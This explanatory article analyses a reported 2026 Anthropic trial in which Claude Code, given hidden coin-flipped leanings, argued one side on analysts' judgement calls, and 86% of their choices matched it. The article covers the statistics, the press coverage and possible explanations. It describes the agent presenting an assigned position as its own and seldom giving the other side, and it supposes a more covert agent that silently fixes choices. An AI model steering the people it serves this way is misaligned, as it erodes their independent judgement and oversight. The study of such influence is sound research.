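# Anthropic's 2026 trial of how an AI agent shapes experts' judgement calls

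## The reported finding and the ideas needed to read it

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a randomised trial of how an AI agent affects the judgement of experts who work with it. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in steps. It reads files, writes and runs code, and checks the output before continuing, while a person gives instructions and reviews the work. The agent in the trial was Claude Code, which Anthropic itself sells.

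In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse a dataset with Claude Code and then recommend a policy. All of them practised causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate the effect of a measure from what merely happened alongside it. Along the way, each analyst faced four choices of method on which competent people can differ. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two options the agent would argue for. The analysts were not told this. Their final choice was the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Afterwards the analysts explained their choices in writing, and 15% of them mentioned the agent.

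The result bears on a common assumption about how experts and AI agents divide their work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the company's own summary of the trial, starts from the assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Many rules for AI rest on the same assumption. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks require the people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions. They object that giving a person this role does not make the oversight reliable, and much of their case concerns the way prolonged use of automation weakens an overseer's skills. The trial concerns the narrower question of whether a skilled person who formally makes every decision also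 makes it independently.

### What the two percentages count

In 86% of decisions, the analyst's choice matched the agent's lean, meaning the option that a coin flip had assigned to the agent. This figure pools the four choices of method, so the fifty analysts made at most 200 decisions in total. People often summarise the trial as "86% of participants followed Claude", which mistakes a share of decisions for a share of people.

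A pooled figure doesn't show how the matches were spread across analysts. The result would be 86% if 43 analysts had followed the agent on every choice and seven on none, or if 22 had followed it on all four choices and the other 28 on three. A minority of analysts would be immune to the agent in the first case, but nobody would be in the second. The 86% therefore cannot be read as a proportion of experts.

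It also does not cover the fifth decision, the recommendation itself, on which the agent had a lean too. The direct effect was smaller there, and Herdagdelen and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance.

The 15%, by contrast, is the share of analysts who mentioned the agent anywhere in their written answers, about seven people. For each decision, the questionnaire asked why the analyst had picked one option over the other, not whether the agent had influenced the choice. A reason about farms or statistics fully answers that question, so leaving out the agent doesn't show that the other 85% were unwilling to admit its influence.

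An older experiment on estate agents shows people denying an influence, rather than only leaving it out as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

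The omission is still striking, because 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had given them. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but that rating covers the whole piece of work, so an analyst could give it sincerely while crediting the agent with a good part of the method.

### How the press reported it

Anthropic describes the coin flip carefully but is imprecise about what "86% of the time" counts. Stephen Turner, who writes a data science newsletter, stayed close to Anthropic's description in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). Turner reported that analysts adopted the preferences assigned to the agent and still felt that the result was theirs. Turner's "almost all" is a generous rounding of 86%, but the account is not misleading.

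The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) went furthest, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The headline says that AI controlled the key decisions of 86% of top experts, and the summary line says that AI led 86% of the experts astray. Both use the wrong denominator for the 86%. The body of the article gives the right one, but more readers will see the headline and summary. "Astray" is also wrong, because it implies that there was a correct choice, and the trial used decisions that had none. "Top experts" is an exaggeration, since nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' professional experience of analysis. The article also describes the 15% as the share who "admitted" that the ideas came from AI, which the questionnaire cannot show.

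German coverage was more sober and made a subtler claim. The technology site heise reported that experts often adopt AI decisions unconsciously. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), whose headline translates as "Experts follow the agent without noticing", gives correct figures throughout. But some experts plainly did notice that they were following the agent. 凤凰网 describes an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing out a plan, read the agent's objections to two parts of it, and then typed a short reply agreeing to use the agent's recommendation. According to KIberblick, no participant suspected that somebody had fixed the agent's position in advance. The headline is therefore right that the experts didn't notice the coin flip, but it is unproven that they didn't notice the agent's influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave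 open whether the analysts were convinced or merely went along.

On four choices of method where either option was defensible, a coin flip decided which option the agent would argue for. Analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without any influence. Because the random assignment establishes a cause, it is fair to say that the agent "influenced", "shaped" or "swayed" their decisions. "Controlled" would be too strong, because analysts chose the other option on about one decision in seven and the agent could move them only by arguing honestly for one side.

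### Decisions without a right answer

The four choices are what Herdagdelen and colleagues call judgement calls, decisions where the evidence allows more than one defensible answer, so the outcome depends on the assumptions of whoever decides. In the trial, a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether an advisory programme had made its members' farms more productive, but it had not defined "productive". An analyst could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Both measures are reasonable, but they can lead to different conclusions about the programme.

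People can easily hand over choices like this to an agent without meaning to. In earlier economic research on the use of Claude Code, Anthropic described a clear division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The choice of productivity measure can determine whether the cooperative keeps its programme, so it is as much a matter of "what" as anything in the analysis, even though it looks like a matter of "how".

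Most research on bad AI advice studies decisions that, unlike judgement calls, have a ground truth, which is a known right answer used to score the person's choice. A typical experiment gives people questions whose answers the researchers know, adds advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and counts how often people accept or override it. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and overriding right advice is called underreliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

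Mammogram reading is a good example because a cancer is either there or not. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers interpreted cases with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled found a significantly smaller share of the difficult cancers when they used the aid. One explanation for such results is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including what one sees. The researchers could detect the harm only because they knew which patients had cancer.

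The definitions don't work without a known right answer. When an analyst follows the agent's advice to measure the harvest per hectare, the advice is neither right nor wrong, so following it can't be counted as overreliance, however little thought the analyst gave it. Ordinary quality control has the same limitation. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors will not find this kind of influence, because the decision contains no error.

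Agreement between analyst and agent would not be evidence of influence either, because both might have picked harvest per hectare, the standard measure, on their own. To show influence, a researcher has to know what the analyst would have chosen had the agent argued the other way. Studying a single analyst can't reveal this, because each analyst makes the decision once, with one agent.

### What the coin flip makes visible

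Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. A coin toss determines which option the agent favours, so the agent's lean cannot depend on the data, the analyst's training or the analyst's existing views. Apart from chance differences, the analysts whose agent argued for option A differ from those whose agent argued for option B only in what the agent told them. If a larger share of the first group chooses A, by more than chance would explain, the agent's lean caused the difference.

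Herdagdelen and colleagues measure this with what they call the flip rate:

flip rate = (share choosing A when the agent leans to A) − (share choosing A when the agent leans to B)

A flip rate of zero means the lean made no difference, and 100 percentage points would mean it settled every case. Pooled over the four choices of method, the flip rate was 72 points. This is equivalent to the 86% agreement rate, because when the coin splits the leans evenly, agreement equals 50% plus half the flip rate (50 + 36 = 86).

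The arithmetic also gives the headline figure a more exact meaning. Suppose that in 72 of 100 decisions the analyst takes whichever side the agent takes, and in the other 28 the analyst would choose the same option regardless. The coin puts the agent on the analyst's side in half of those 28, which adds 14 matches by luck and brings the total to 86. So the lean decided roughly 72 decisions in 100, assuming that no analyst picked an option out of resistance to the agent. If some did, the number who followed the lean must have been higher than 72, though no higher than 86.

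Any single analyst may well have been sensible to change their mind, because the agent gave honest reasons and a sensible expert responds to good reasons. But the strength of the case for one option over the other cannot explain the pattern across the group, because chance decided which reasons each analyst heard. An analyst whose agent favoured harvest per hectare heard sound arguments for that measure, while another analyst with the same data heard sound arguments for harvest per unit of cost, and mostly each accepted what they heard.

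The flip rate does not show which analysts the agent moved, whether any decision got worse, or why the agent had an effect. KIberblick explains the result by anchoring, the pull that the first value or option presented exerts on later judgements, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The timing fits this explanation, since the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the decisions, and many analysts probably had no view yet. (Separately, 77% of analysts repeated the agent's arguments.) But the coin varied which side the agent took, not when it spoke, and the agent gave arguments for its suggestion, which a bare anchor such as a listing price does not include. Automation bias is just as hard to isolate. Testing for it would take a second group of analysts who heard the same case from a human colleague, and every adviser in this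 trial was an AI. An analyst who gave way to the first suggestion, one who trusted the machine and one who would have accepted the argument from anybody all add to the 72 points in the same way.

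## How the trial was set up

The 72-point figure comes from fifty people who all did the same job with the same agent. How far it applies to anyone else depends on who those fifty people were, what they had to decide and how the agent behaved.

### Who took part

凤凰网, which gives the fullest press account of the design, reports that the researchers recruited 61 professional analysts from a pool they had already screened. Fifty did the task with Claude Code, and the other eleven did it without AI, for comparison. All fifty could program fluently in Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, and 90% of them rated their own skill as "proficient" or "expert".

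Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the analysts' experience. KIberblick reports that nearly a third of the fifty, or about 16 people, had worked in analysis for two years or less. Since 90% of the group, or 45 people, rated themselves proficient or expert, at least 11 or so of those 16 must have done so. 凤凰网 adds that 65% had either a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. Somebody in a first job with a new master's degree would count towards that figure, and the other 35% had neither.

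The paper's title calls the analysts experts, but the abstract's term, "causal-inference practitioners", is safer. Passing a test is better evidence of skill than a self-rating, and this test covered the knowledge an analyst needs to choose between two statistical methods. It could not measure the judgement people acquire from seeing their own analyses go wrong. The analysts were competent professionals, some of them junior, who were new to agriculture.

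This would matter less if seniority made no difference to how people respond to the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, states that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's effect. But a comparison of about 16 newcomers with about 34 others could easily miss a moderate difference, so the trial is only weak evidence that veterans wouldn't resist the agent.

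### The cooperative's question

Each analyst played the lead analyst of Greenfields, the fictional cooperative. Greenfields offered its member farms an optional advisory service, and about 40% had enrolled. Its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4% but had not defined productivity. Press accounts differ on who pays for the service. 凤凰网 reports that members pay, while IT之家 reports that the cooperative subsidises it. Both could be right if the subsidy covers only part of the fee.

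The analysts worked for about an hour in a browser version of the code editor VS Code, where they could use Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting. According to IT之家, each analyst had to submit a structured report containing a point estimate (their best single figure for the gain), a confidence interval (the range of gains reasonably compatible with the data) and a recommendation.

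The trial was randomised, but the farm data used in it were observational, because farms had chosen whether to enrol in the advice programme. Farmers who enrol may be keener or better organised than their neighbours, in which case they would harvest more even without the advice. The analyst had to separate the effect of the programme from these existing differences.

Turner reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the design, which gives two options for each of the five decisions:

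| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences | Comparison of levels, with adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

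### The case for each option

凤凰网 reports that each choice of method could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. With a threshold of 3–4%, a shift of that size is enough to reverse the board's decision. The examples below use invented figures to show how this can happen.

The first choice is how to measure the outcome. If the advice raises yield per hectare by 6% but farms spend 5% more per hectare to achieve it, yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.06 ÷ 1.05). The 6% gain is comfortably above the board's threshold and the 1% gain is far below it, so the result depends on which measure the analyst chooses. Yield per hectare doesn't change with the price of fuel or fertiliser. But members live on what remains after costs, so a bigger harvest may be of little use to them if it costs almost proportionally more to grow. The board should decide which measure suits the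 cooperative, based on whether its members are shorter of land or of money.

The comparison method has to account for the enrolled farms' head start. An analyst can compare enrolled farms with the others once the programme is running, and adjust statistically for recorded differences such as soil and size. This works if the records cover every relevant difference. With difference-in-differences, the analyst instead calculates how much the enrolled farms improved after the programme began, then subtracts how much the other farms improved over the same period. A lasting advantage, such as a more capable farmer, cancels out because it was there both before and after.

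Suppose that yields on enrolled farms rose from 5.0 to 5.4 tonnes per hectare while yields on the others rose from 4.0 to 4.3. Under difference-in-differences, the programme's estimated effect is the 0.4-tonne gain minus the 0.3-tonne gain, or 0.1 tonnes. That is about 2% more than the 5.3 tonnes expected without the programme. A comparison of levels starts from the final gap of 1.1 tonnes. If soil and size account for 0.8 tonnes of that, the remaining 0.3 tonnes are a gain of about 6%.

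Each method depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm. The 6% is too high if the enrolled farmers were better at farming in ways that nobody recorded. The 2% is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the programme. It is too low if the enrolled farms were already producing close to the most their land could, because they would then have improved less than the others. It could also be too high if farmers signed up after an unusually bad harvest, because they would probably have recovered anyway, and difference-in-differences would count the recovery as an effect of the advice.

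The estimate can cover either the farms that enrolled or the whole membership. Statisticians call the first the average effect on the treated, and distinguish it from the average effect on everyone. If the programme raises yields by 5% on the 40% of farms that enrolled and would raise them by 1% on the rest, the average for the whole membership is 2.6%. The analyst has direct evidence only for the enrolled farms, which are also the ones that would lose the service if the board closed it. A roll-out would reach every member, which favours the wider estimate even though it involves some guesswork about farms that have never had the advice. However, a roll-out would add only the farms that have not enrolled, and neither estimate isolates the effect on them.

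Weighting raises a similar problem. The cooperative might have ten farms, one of which grows half the total harvest. If the programme raises that farm's yield by 7% and the yields of the other nine by 2% each, the average gain is 2.5% when every farm counts equally and 4.5% when farms are weighted by production. The lower figure is the relevant one if the cooperative exists to serve its members equally, and the higher one is relevant if its income depends on the total harvest it sells.

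Four choices with two options each allow sixteen analyses, and switching between them can change the recommendation from "roll out" to "discontinue" even when the code has no errors. Real research has the same weakness. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on an earlier project in which many teams analysed whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs explained much of the variation between the teams' results, because those beliefs influenced their choice of methods. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to measure how many immigrants a country already had, while also using a narrower set of countries and a single survey question as the outcome. Pro-immigration teams more often measured arrivals, covered more countries or combined several questions into a scale. These choices closely resemble the Greenfields decisions about outcome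 and coverage.

The recommendation differs from the four choices of method because the board's threshold largely determines it once an analyst has an estimate. Analysts still have some discretion, since an estimate of 3.5% falls inside the board's range and an estimate of 5% may have a confidence interval of 1% to 9%. 凤凰网 also mentions a compromise that analysts could recommend, a one-year trial period. The agent never leaned towards that answer, so the 50% benchmark for chance agreement, which suits the choices of method, does not apply to the recommendation.

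### The hidden instructions

A separate coin flip set the agent's lean on each of the five decisions, so an agent could have any of 32 sets of leans, with fewer than two analysts per set on average. This makes efficient use of a small group because every analyst contributes to the estimate for every decision, with about 25 on each side. But the trial provides little evidence about combinations of decisions, such as whether an analyst who had accepted the agent's outcome measure was more willing to accept its weighting too.

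The agent received its leans through a system prompt, a set of instructions given to a model before the conversation starts and normally hidden from the user. According to 凤凰网, the agent had to treat the assigned lean as its own view, raise it unprompted when the analysis reached the relevant decision, and defend it with the strongest reasoning the data would support. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it was free to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

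The paper describes this as making "the best honest case", which is fair as far as the data and arguments go. But a coin flip had decided the agent's position, which the agent presented as its own view. When a colleague who knows statistics prefers one method, that preference is evidence, because the colleague has presumably weighed both. Analysts who gave the agent's preference some weight were following a habit that usually serves people well, but they had no way of knowing that in this trial the preference carried no information.

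The ban on hiding things covered results but not arguments, so an agent could report every unfavourable number and still leave out the reasons for choosing the other option. According to KIberblick, it rarely explained why a competent professional might choose that option.

Permission to back down probably made little difference on most of the decisions. Evidence can't contradict the view that every farm should count equally in the way it can contradict a claim about how much the harvest grew. The same is true of the choice of outcome and, largely, of which farms to cover. Evidence had more bearing on the comparison method, since an analyst with enough earlier data can check whether the two groups of farms were improving at the same pace before the programme began. It also had more bearing on the recommendation, where an estimate could be far above or below the threshold.

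Assigning the options directly also avoided a problem seen in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, where two coding agents were given a stated belief about immigration and their estimates showed no detectable shift. If Herdagdelen and colleagues had only told the agent to believe in the advisory programme, it might have chosen much the same methods as before, leaving the analysts with nothing different to respond to.

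### Hypotheses and registration

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four hypotheses. Two were that analysts would choose an option more often when the agent favoured it, one for the four choices of method taken together and one for the recommendation. The third was that the agent's lean on the recommendation would make analysts more likely to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, for instance a roll-out after finding a gain of only 1%. The fourth was that analysts who had already taken a side on a choice of method would switch more often when the agent argued against them than when it agreed with them.

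The hypothesis about switching sides needs a comparison because people sometimes change their minds unprompted. It applies only to decisions where an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. The agent gave its view first on 77% of decisions, so less than a quarter of them could be used to test this hypothesis. The results clearly supported the hypotheses about choices of method and switching sides, but not the two about the recommendation.

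Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research records, but KIberblick reports that they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration means publishing a dated plan for analysing the data. Researchers who do this before any data come in cannot try several analyses and then present the most striking one as the one they had planned. The 17 participants could make up about a third of the fifty analysts who used the agent. The researchers could therefore have seen some results before they fixed the plan, although KIberblick does not suggest that they did.

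The delay hardly matters for the main finding. In the worst case, the first 17 analysts all used the agent and followed its lean on all 68 of their choices of method. An agreement rate of 86% across 200 choices is 172 matches, so the other 33 analysts would still have matched the lean on 104 of their 132 choices, which is 79% and far above 50%. The researchers also had little freedom in the calculation, which mostly consists of counting how often a choice matched a coin flip. They had some discretion in classifying analyses that fit neither option neatly, but that could not plausibly produce an effect this large.

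The late plan leaves the result for the recommendation more exposed, because the researchers had to decide how to count analysts who proposed a one-year trial. But a late plan is most suspicious when a result only just reaches significance, and the effect on the recommendation was not significant. One of the paper's more striking claims, that the four leans on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, comes from an exploratory analysis. The registered plan did not specify that analysis, so the claim needs confirming in a new trial.

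### What the design limits

KIberblick lists four limits that the researchers acknowledge, though some are more serious than others: the agent was instructed to take sides, the trial used only one task, the data were synthetic, and the analysts were new to the subject.

The main limit on the result is that the agent was instructed to argue for a side on every decision. An ordinary agent might lay out both options, ask which the analyst prefers, or pick one without comment. The 72 points therefore measure how far persistent one-sided advice can move analysts, not how often agents give such advice in normal use. All fifty analysts had this kind of agent, so there was also no comparison group to show what similar people would have chosen with a balanced one.

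The figure of 72 points may not be an upper limit, because the honesty rules prohibited tactics that might have worked better. The agent also had to raise each decision openly, which gave the analyst a chance to disagree. An agent that wrote code for yield per hectare and reported the result as "productivity" might have more influence over the choice, since the analyst might never notice there was a decision to make.

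The synthetic data cast less doubt on how often analysts agreed with the agent than on how much that agreement mattered. The researchers could build a dataset in which every choice changed the estimate. In a real cooperative's records, yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost might support the same conclusion, and the agent's influence on the choice would then do little harm. The fictional setting matters more. An analyst who doesn't know what a client means by "productive" would normally ask the client, but the Greenfields board did not exist, so the agent was the obvious one to ask. Analysts may also give way more easily in an exercise than when their reputation or a farmer's income is at stake, although plenty of real analysis is done in a hurry and with little scrutiny.

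Unfamiliarity with farming affects some of the decisions more than others. Outcome, coverage and weighting all depend on what a cooperative is for, and somebody who had worked in one for years would probably have firm views on them. The comparison method is the decision closest to these analysts' own training. If expertise protected people, the lean should have had clearly less effect there, but 凤凰网 reports 82% agreement on that decision, only slightly below the overall rate. This is one comparison among four decisions that differ in other ways too, so it is only modest evidence against the idea that an agriculture specialist would have resisted the lean.

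Because the trial used a single task, all five of an analyst's decisions came from one session of about an hour with the same agent. An analyst who had just watched the agent write working code might have trusted its advice on weighting for that reason, and the trial cannot separate this effect from that of the advice itself. A project that lasts several weeks gives people time to reconsider and colleagues time to object. It also involves far more than five decisions, and an analyst with a deadline is unlikely to think hard about each of them.

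## What the analysts chose while working with the agent

The registered plan of Herdagdelen and colleagues set out four comparisons, each measuring how much the analysts' behaviour changed with the side the agent took.

| What the analysts did | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a given option on a choice of method | 72 points | below 0.001 | 60 to 83 |
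| Recommended a given policy | 17 points | 0.069 | about −1 to 35 |
| Recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 | about −5 to 51 |
| Abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 | about 29 to 77 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lean had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 0.05. The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. 凤凰网 reports the interval for the choices of method, and the other three are rough reconstructions. The two in the middle rows are derived from the p-values on the assumption that the tests were two-sided, and they would be wider if the tests were one-sided. The interval for abandoned sides is based on the number of cases, and it is somewhat too narrow if the same analysts supplied several of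 them.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the effect on the choices of method or the abandoned sides. The direct effect on the recommendation is uncertain, because the interval of −1 to 35 points includes both no effect and an effect that would swing a third of the recommendations. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so this comparison had about 25 people in each group. With groups that small, a simple comparison needs a true effect of about 40 points to have a four-in-five chance of reaching significance.

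### From agreement to influence

A line of algebra shows why a flip rate of 72 points goes with an agreement rate of 86%. Call *a* the share of analysts who choose option A when their agent leans to A, and *b* the share who choose A when their agent leans to B. The flip rate is *a* − *b*. Among analysts whose agent leans to A, the agreement rate is *a*. Among those whose agent leans to B, it is 1 − *b*, because there the analysts who agree with the agent are the ones who don't choose A. If the two groups are the same size, the overall agreement rate is the average:

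agreement rate = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = (1 + flip rate) / 2

The ends of the interval for the flip rate, 0.60 and 0.83, correspond to agreement rates of 80% and about 92%.

The formula only works if the groups are the same size. Suppose all fifty analysts would measure the harvest per hectare whatever the agent said, and the coin happened to assign 30 of the 50 agents to favor that measure. Agreement would be 60%, which would suggest that the agent had some influence, but the flip rate would correctly be zero.

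Even with equal groups, the agreement rate overstates influence. About 72 of its 86 points reflect the lean, and the other 14, or about one match in six, are luck, assuming that nobody chose against the agent just to be contrary. Luck would account for a larger share of matches at lower agreement rates, such as two in three at 60%.

凤凰网 also gives the agreement rate for each choice, from which the formula yields an approximate flip rate:

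| Choice of method | Agreement rate | Approximate flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | 81% | 62 points |

The agent had a large influence on all four choices. An 11-point gap in agreement between outcome and coverage becomes a 22-point gap in influence. But the difference is only five or six people out of fifty, which chance could explain, so the order of the four choices is only weak evidence about why analysts followed the agent.

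### How the agent could shape a recommendation without arguing for it

According to 凤凰网, 54% of analysts recommended a roll-out when their agent favoured one, and 36% did so when it opposed one. The researchers attribute this weaker effect to the board's threshold, which leaves little room for argument once an analyst has an estimate.

If that is right, the agent's total influence on the recommendation was larger than 17 points, because the agent had already helped to determine the estimate. In an invented example, the estimate starts at 3.5% and each of the four choices of method raises or lowers it by one point. Of the sixteen possible combinations of choices, five push the estimate up to 5.5% or more and five push it down to 1.5% or less. In the other six, the choices cancel out and the estimate stays at 3.5%, inside the board's range.

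An analyst who follows the agent's every lean on method then has a fairly clear recommendation in ten of the sixteen cases, before the agent argues for any policy. The agent's lean on the recommendation can matter only in the six balanced cases. If it decided half of those, its direct effect would be about 19 points, close to what the trial found, even though the agent's advice would have gone into every estimate.

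The separate coin flips also meant that an agent's leans often conflicted. It might argue for methods that raised the estimate and then for closing the programme. An agent that consistently favoured one policy could choose all its leans to support that policy. In the invented example, it could bring the estimate to 7.5% without mentioning a roll-out. The trial did not test such an agent, and the 17-point direct effect it measured is weak evidence of how much one could achieve.

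The best evidence for this indirect route is the exploratory analysis in which the four leans on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so using the leans cut wrong guesses by slightly more than half, from 39% to 18%.

These percentages leave out analysts who recommended neither policy, so they cover fewer than fifty people. The published figures are consistent with about 38 analysts giving a clear recommendation, 23 of them for a roll-out, and about 12 others preferring a compromise such as the one-year trial. If so, the leans predicted 31 recommendations correctly, eight more than the simple guess.

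Eight extra correct predictions are a respectable but imprecise result. A model that weights four leans to fit 38 cases will usually do slightly better than the simple guess even if the leans are irrelevant. The usual safeguard is to test the model on analysts whose answers weren't used to fit it. Without that test, 82% is probably somewhat too high.

Anthropic states the finding more boldly. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, quotes the company as writing that it could largely predict an analyst's recommendation "from the coin flips alone, before they had even started the task". The coin flips came before the task, but the researchers made the prediction afterwards, when they already had the recommendations. Anyone with the dataset could have made a real forecast by running all sixteen analyses,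 checking which clear the threshold, and writing down the expected recommendation for each set of leans. Researchers repeating the trial could do this before the first analyst starts.

The mechanism is nonetheless plausible, because the leans determined most of the choices that produced the estimate. KIberblick reports that the researchers warn against treating the weak direct effect as reassurance. The warning is justified, because an organisation that guarded only the final recommendation would be guarding the step where the agent had the least left to influence.

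If it held up, the lean's effect on how often analysts recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate would be the most troubling of the four registered results. Following the agent in these cases is close to an error, because the analyst ignores the board's own criterion unless the report gives another reason for the recommendation. But the reconstructed interval runs from −5 to 51 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one. The result is a reason to repeat the comparison with more people.

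### What happened in the conversations

In the conversation logs, the agent was the first to take a side on 77% of decisions, or about 154. On 39%, or about 78, the analyst never took a side or asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick. The agent rarely volunteered the case for the other option, so that case probably never came up on many of those 78 decisions. The analysis still had to use one of the options, and because the agent was writing the code, an analyst who typed nothing about the decision usually left it to the agent.

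Turner connects the trial with how readily people accept an AI's suggestions without much thought. The 39% is a poor measure of this because the logs record only what analysts typed. An analyst can consider a suggestion for a minute and move on without replying. An analyst who typed "yes, per hectare" straight after the agent's suggestion may also have counted as taking a side without having thought about it.

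The most informative decisions are the 38 on which the analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other side, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The only plausible counts behind these percentages are 12 of 20 and 1 of 18. The 6% rate is a useful baseline because it shows that these analysts seldom changed their minds unprompted. The comparison is still randomized, since a coin flip decided whether the agent would agree with the side the analyst had already taken.

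The analysts had taken a side first on 38 of the 200 decisions. Of these, 29 (76%) ended in agreement with the agent, equivalent to a flip rate of about 53 points. In 12 of the 29, the analyst switched to the agent's side, and in the other 17, the agent supported the analyst's choice and the analyst kept it. If 172 of all 200 decisions matched the agent's lean, then so did 143 (88%) of the 162 on which the analyst had not taken a side first, equivalent to a flip rate of about 77 points.

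The agent had about a third less influence when analysts had stated a view first, but stating a view may explain little of that difference. The trial didn't randomly assign analysts to state a view first, and those who did may have been more confident or better informed to begin with. Anchoring on the first suggestion may explain many of the other decisions, but in the 20 where the agent opposed a view the analyst had already stated, analysts still gave up that view more often than not.

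The analyst who planned for 40 minutes and then accepted the agent's changes is one such case. 凤凰网 takes the story from a post on X by Alex Tamkin, one of the researchers. Claude Code first wrote the code for the analyst's plan unchanged, and only then recommended changing the two choices that went against its own leanings. The analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

凤凰网 adds that the analyst first sat in silence at the screen, a detail that no chat log could contain. The rest of the story shows that an analyst can prepare carefully and still be influenced by the agent. Tamkin presumably picked it because it was striking, though, and nobody has told the story of an analyst who made one of the eight choices that analysts kept despite the agent's objections. The reply is also hard to interpret. A person might type it after finding both arguments convincing, or because the hour was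 running out and neither point seemed worth disputing.

### Persuasion, indifference, effort and trust

The most flattering explanation for what the analysts did is that the agent persuaded them with good arguments. The agent gave honest reasons, and such reasons existed for both options on every choice of method. An analyst new to farming might never have considered that yield per unit of cost changes with the price of fuel, and could sensibly decide to measure yield per hectare instead after the agent mentioned it. The 12 switches under opposition fit this explanation well, because those analysts already had an opinion that the arguments could change.

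This explanation works less well for the comparison method, where the arguments on both sides are textbook material. The agent can't have told most of these analysts much that was new, yet the flip rate was about 64 points. But a well-timed reminder can persuade people who know both arguments, since they don't always have both in mind.

An analyst persuaded by one side's arguments has also endorsed a choice less strongly than it may feel. Turner's standard for signing an analysis is being able to explain why its choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who had listened carefully to the agent could explain the fit, but would usually have had to ask how the alternatives might change the conclusions, because the agent seldom volunteered that.

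The researchers picked decisions on which both options were defensible, so an analyst might have thought either would do and accepted the agent's choice without being persuaded. That would not be a failure of independence, just as it isn't one when somebody who doesn't mind where a group eats accepts the first suggestion. If most analysts were indifferent, the agent could settle most of their choices without overriding any view they held. Indifference probably accounts for a good share of the 162 decisions on which no analyst had taken a side before the agent did.

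But each choice could move the estimate by several points, and the board would act on the result, so an analyst who really regarded two measures as equally good had a reason to calculate both and tell the board if the results differed. This takes little extra time when an agent is writing the code, though the structured report may have discouraged it by requiring a single best estimate. Indifference is also a poor explanation for the 20 contested decisions. Analysts who have named a preference are not wholly indifferent, and those whose agent agreed with them almost never switched to the other option. Some of those preferences may still have been mild, and so easy to give up.

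A related explanation is that the analysts were saving effort, since they had a report to finish and evaluating an argument about weighting takes more work than accepting it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) offers some support from a similar kind of task. Twenty professionals with differing data science skills took a hiring assessment that a major US company uses, all with the same AI agent, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often gave up some of that speed to divide the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output.

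The link between delegation and invalid work could reflect other differences between people, because there were only twenty participants and they chose how much to delegate. If the link is real, these professionals accepted lower quality to get more done. The experts' habits of scrutiny might not have helped in Anthropic's trial, though, because scrutiny catches errors and the agent's leanings were not errors.

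Effort cannot be the whole explanation either. The analyst in Tamkin's story had already done the hard part by reading the material and forming a plan. Keeping the plan would have taken one short sentence, as much typing as giving it up. The analyst may have saved the effort of working out whether the agent's objections were any good. An agent also makes it unusually easy to change course. Somebody working alone has to rewrite the code to switch statistical methods, which gives them a practical reason to defend their original choice. Somebody using Claude Code doesn't have that reason, because the agent rewrites the code for them.

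The remaining possibility is that the analysts trusted the agent because it had written working code, and reasonably assumed that its preferences were well founded. If so, the analysts behaved well, but the experiment gave them misleading evidence.

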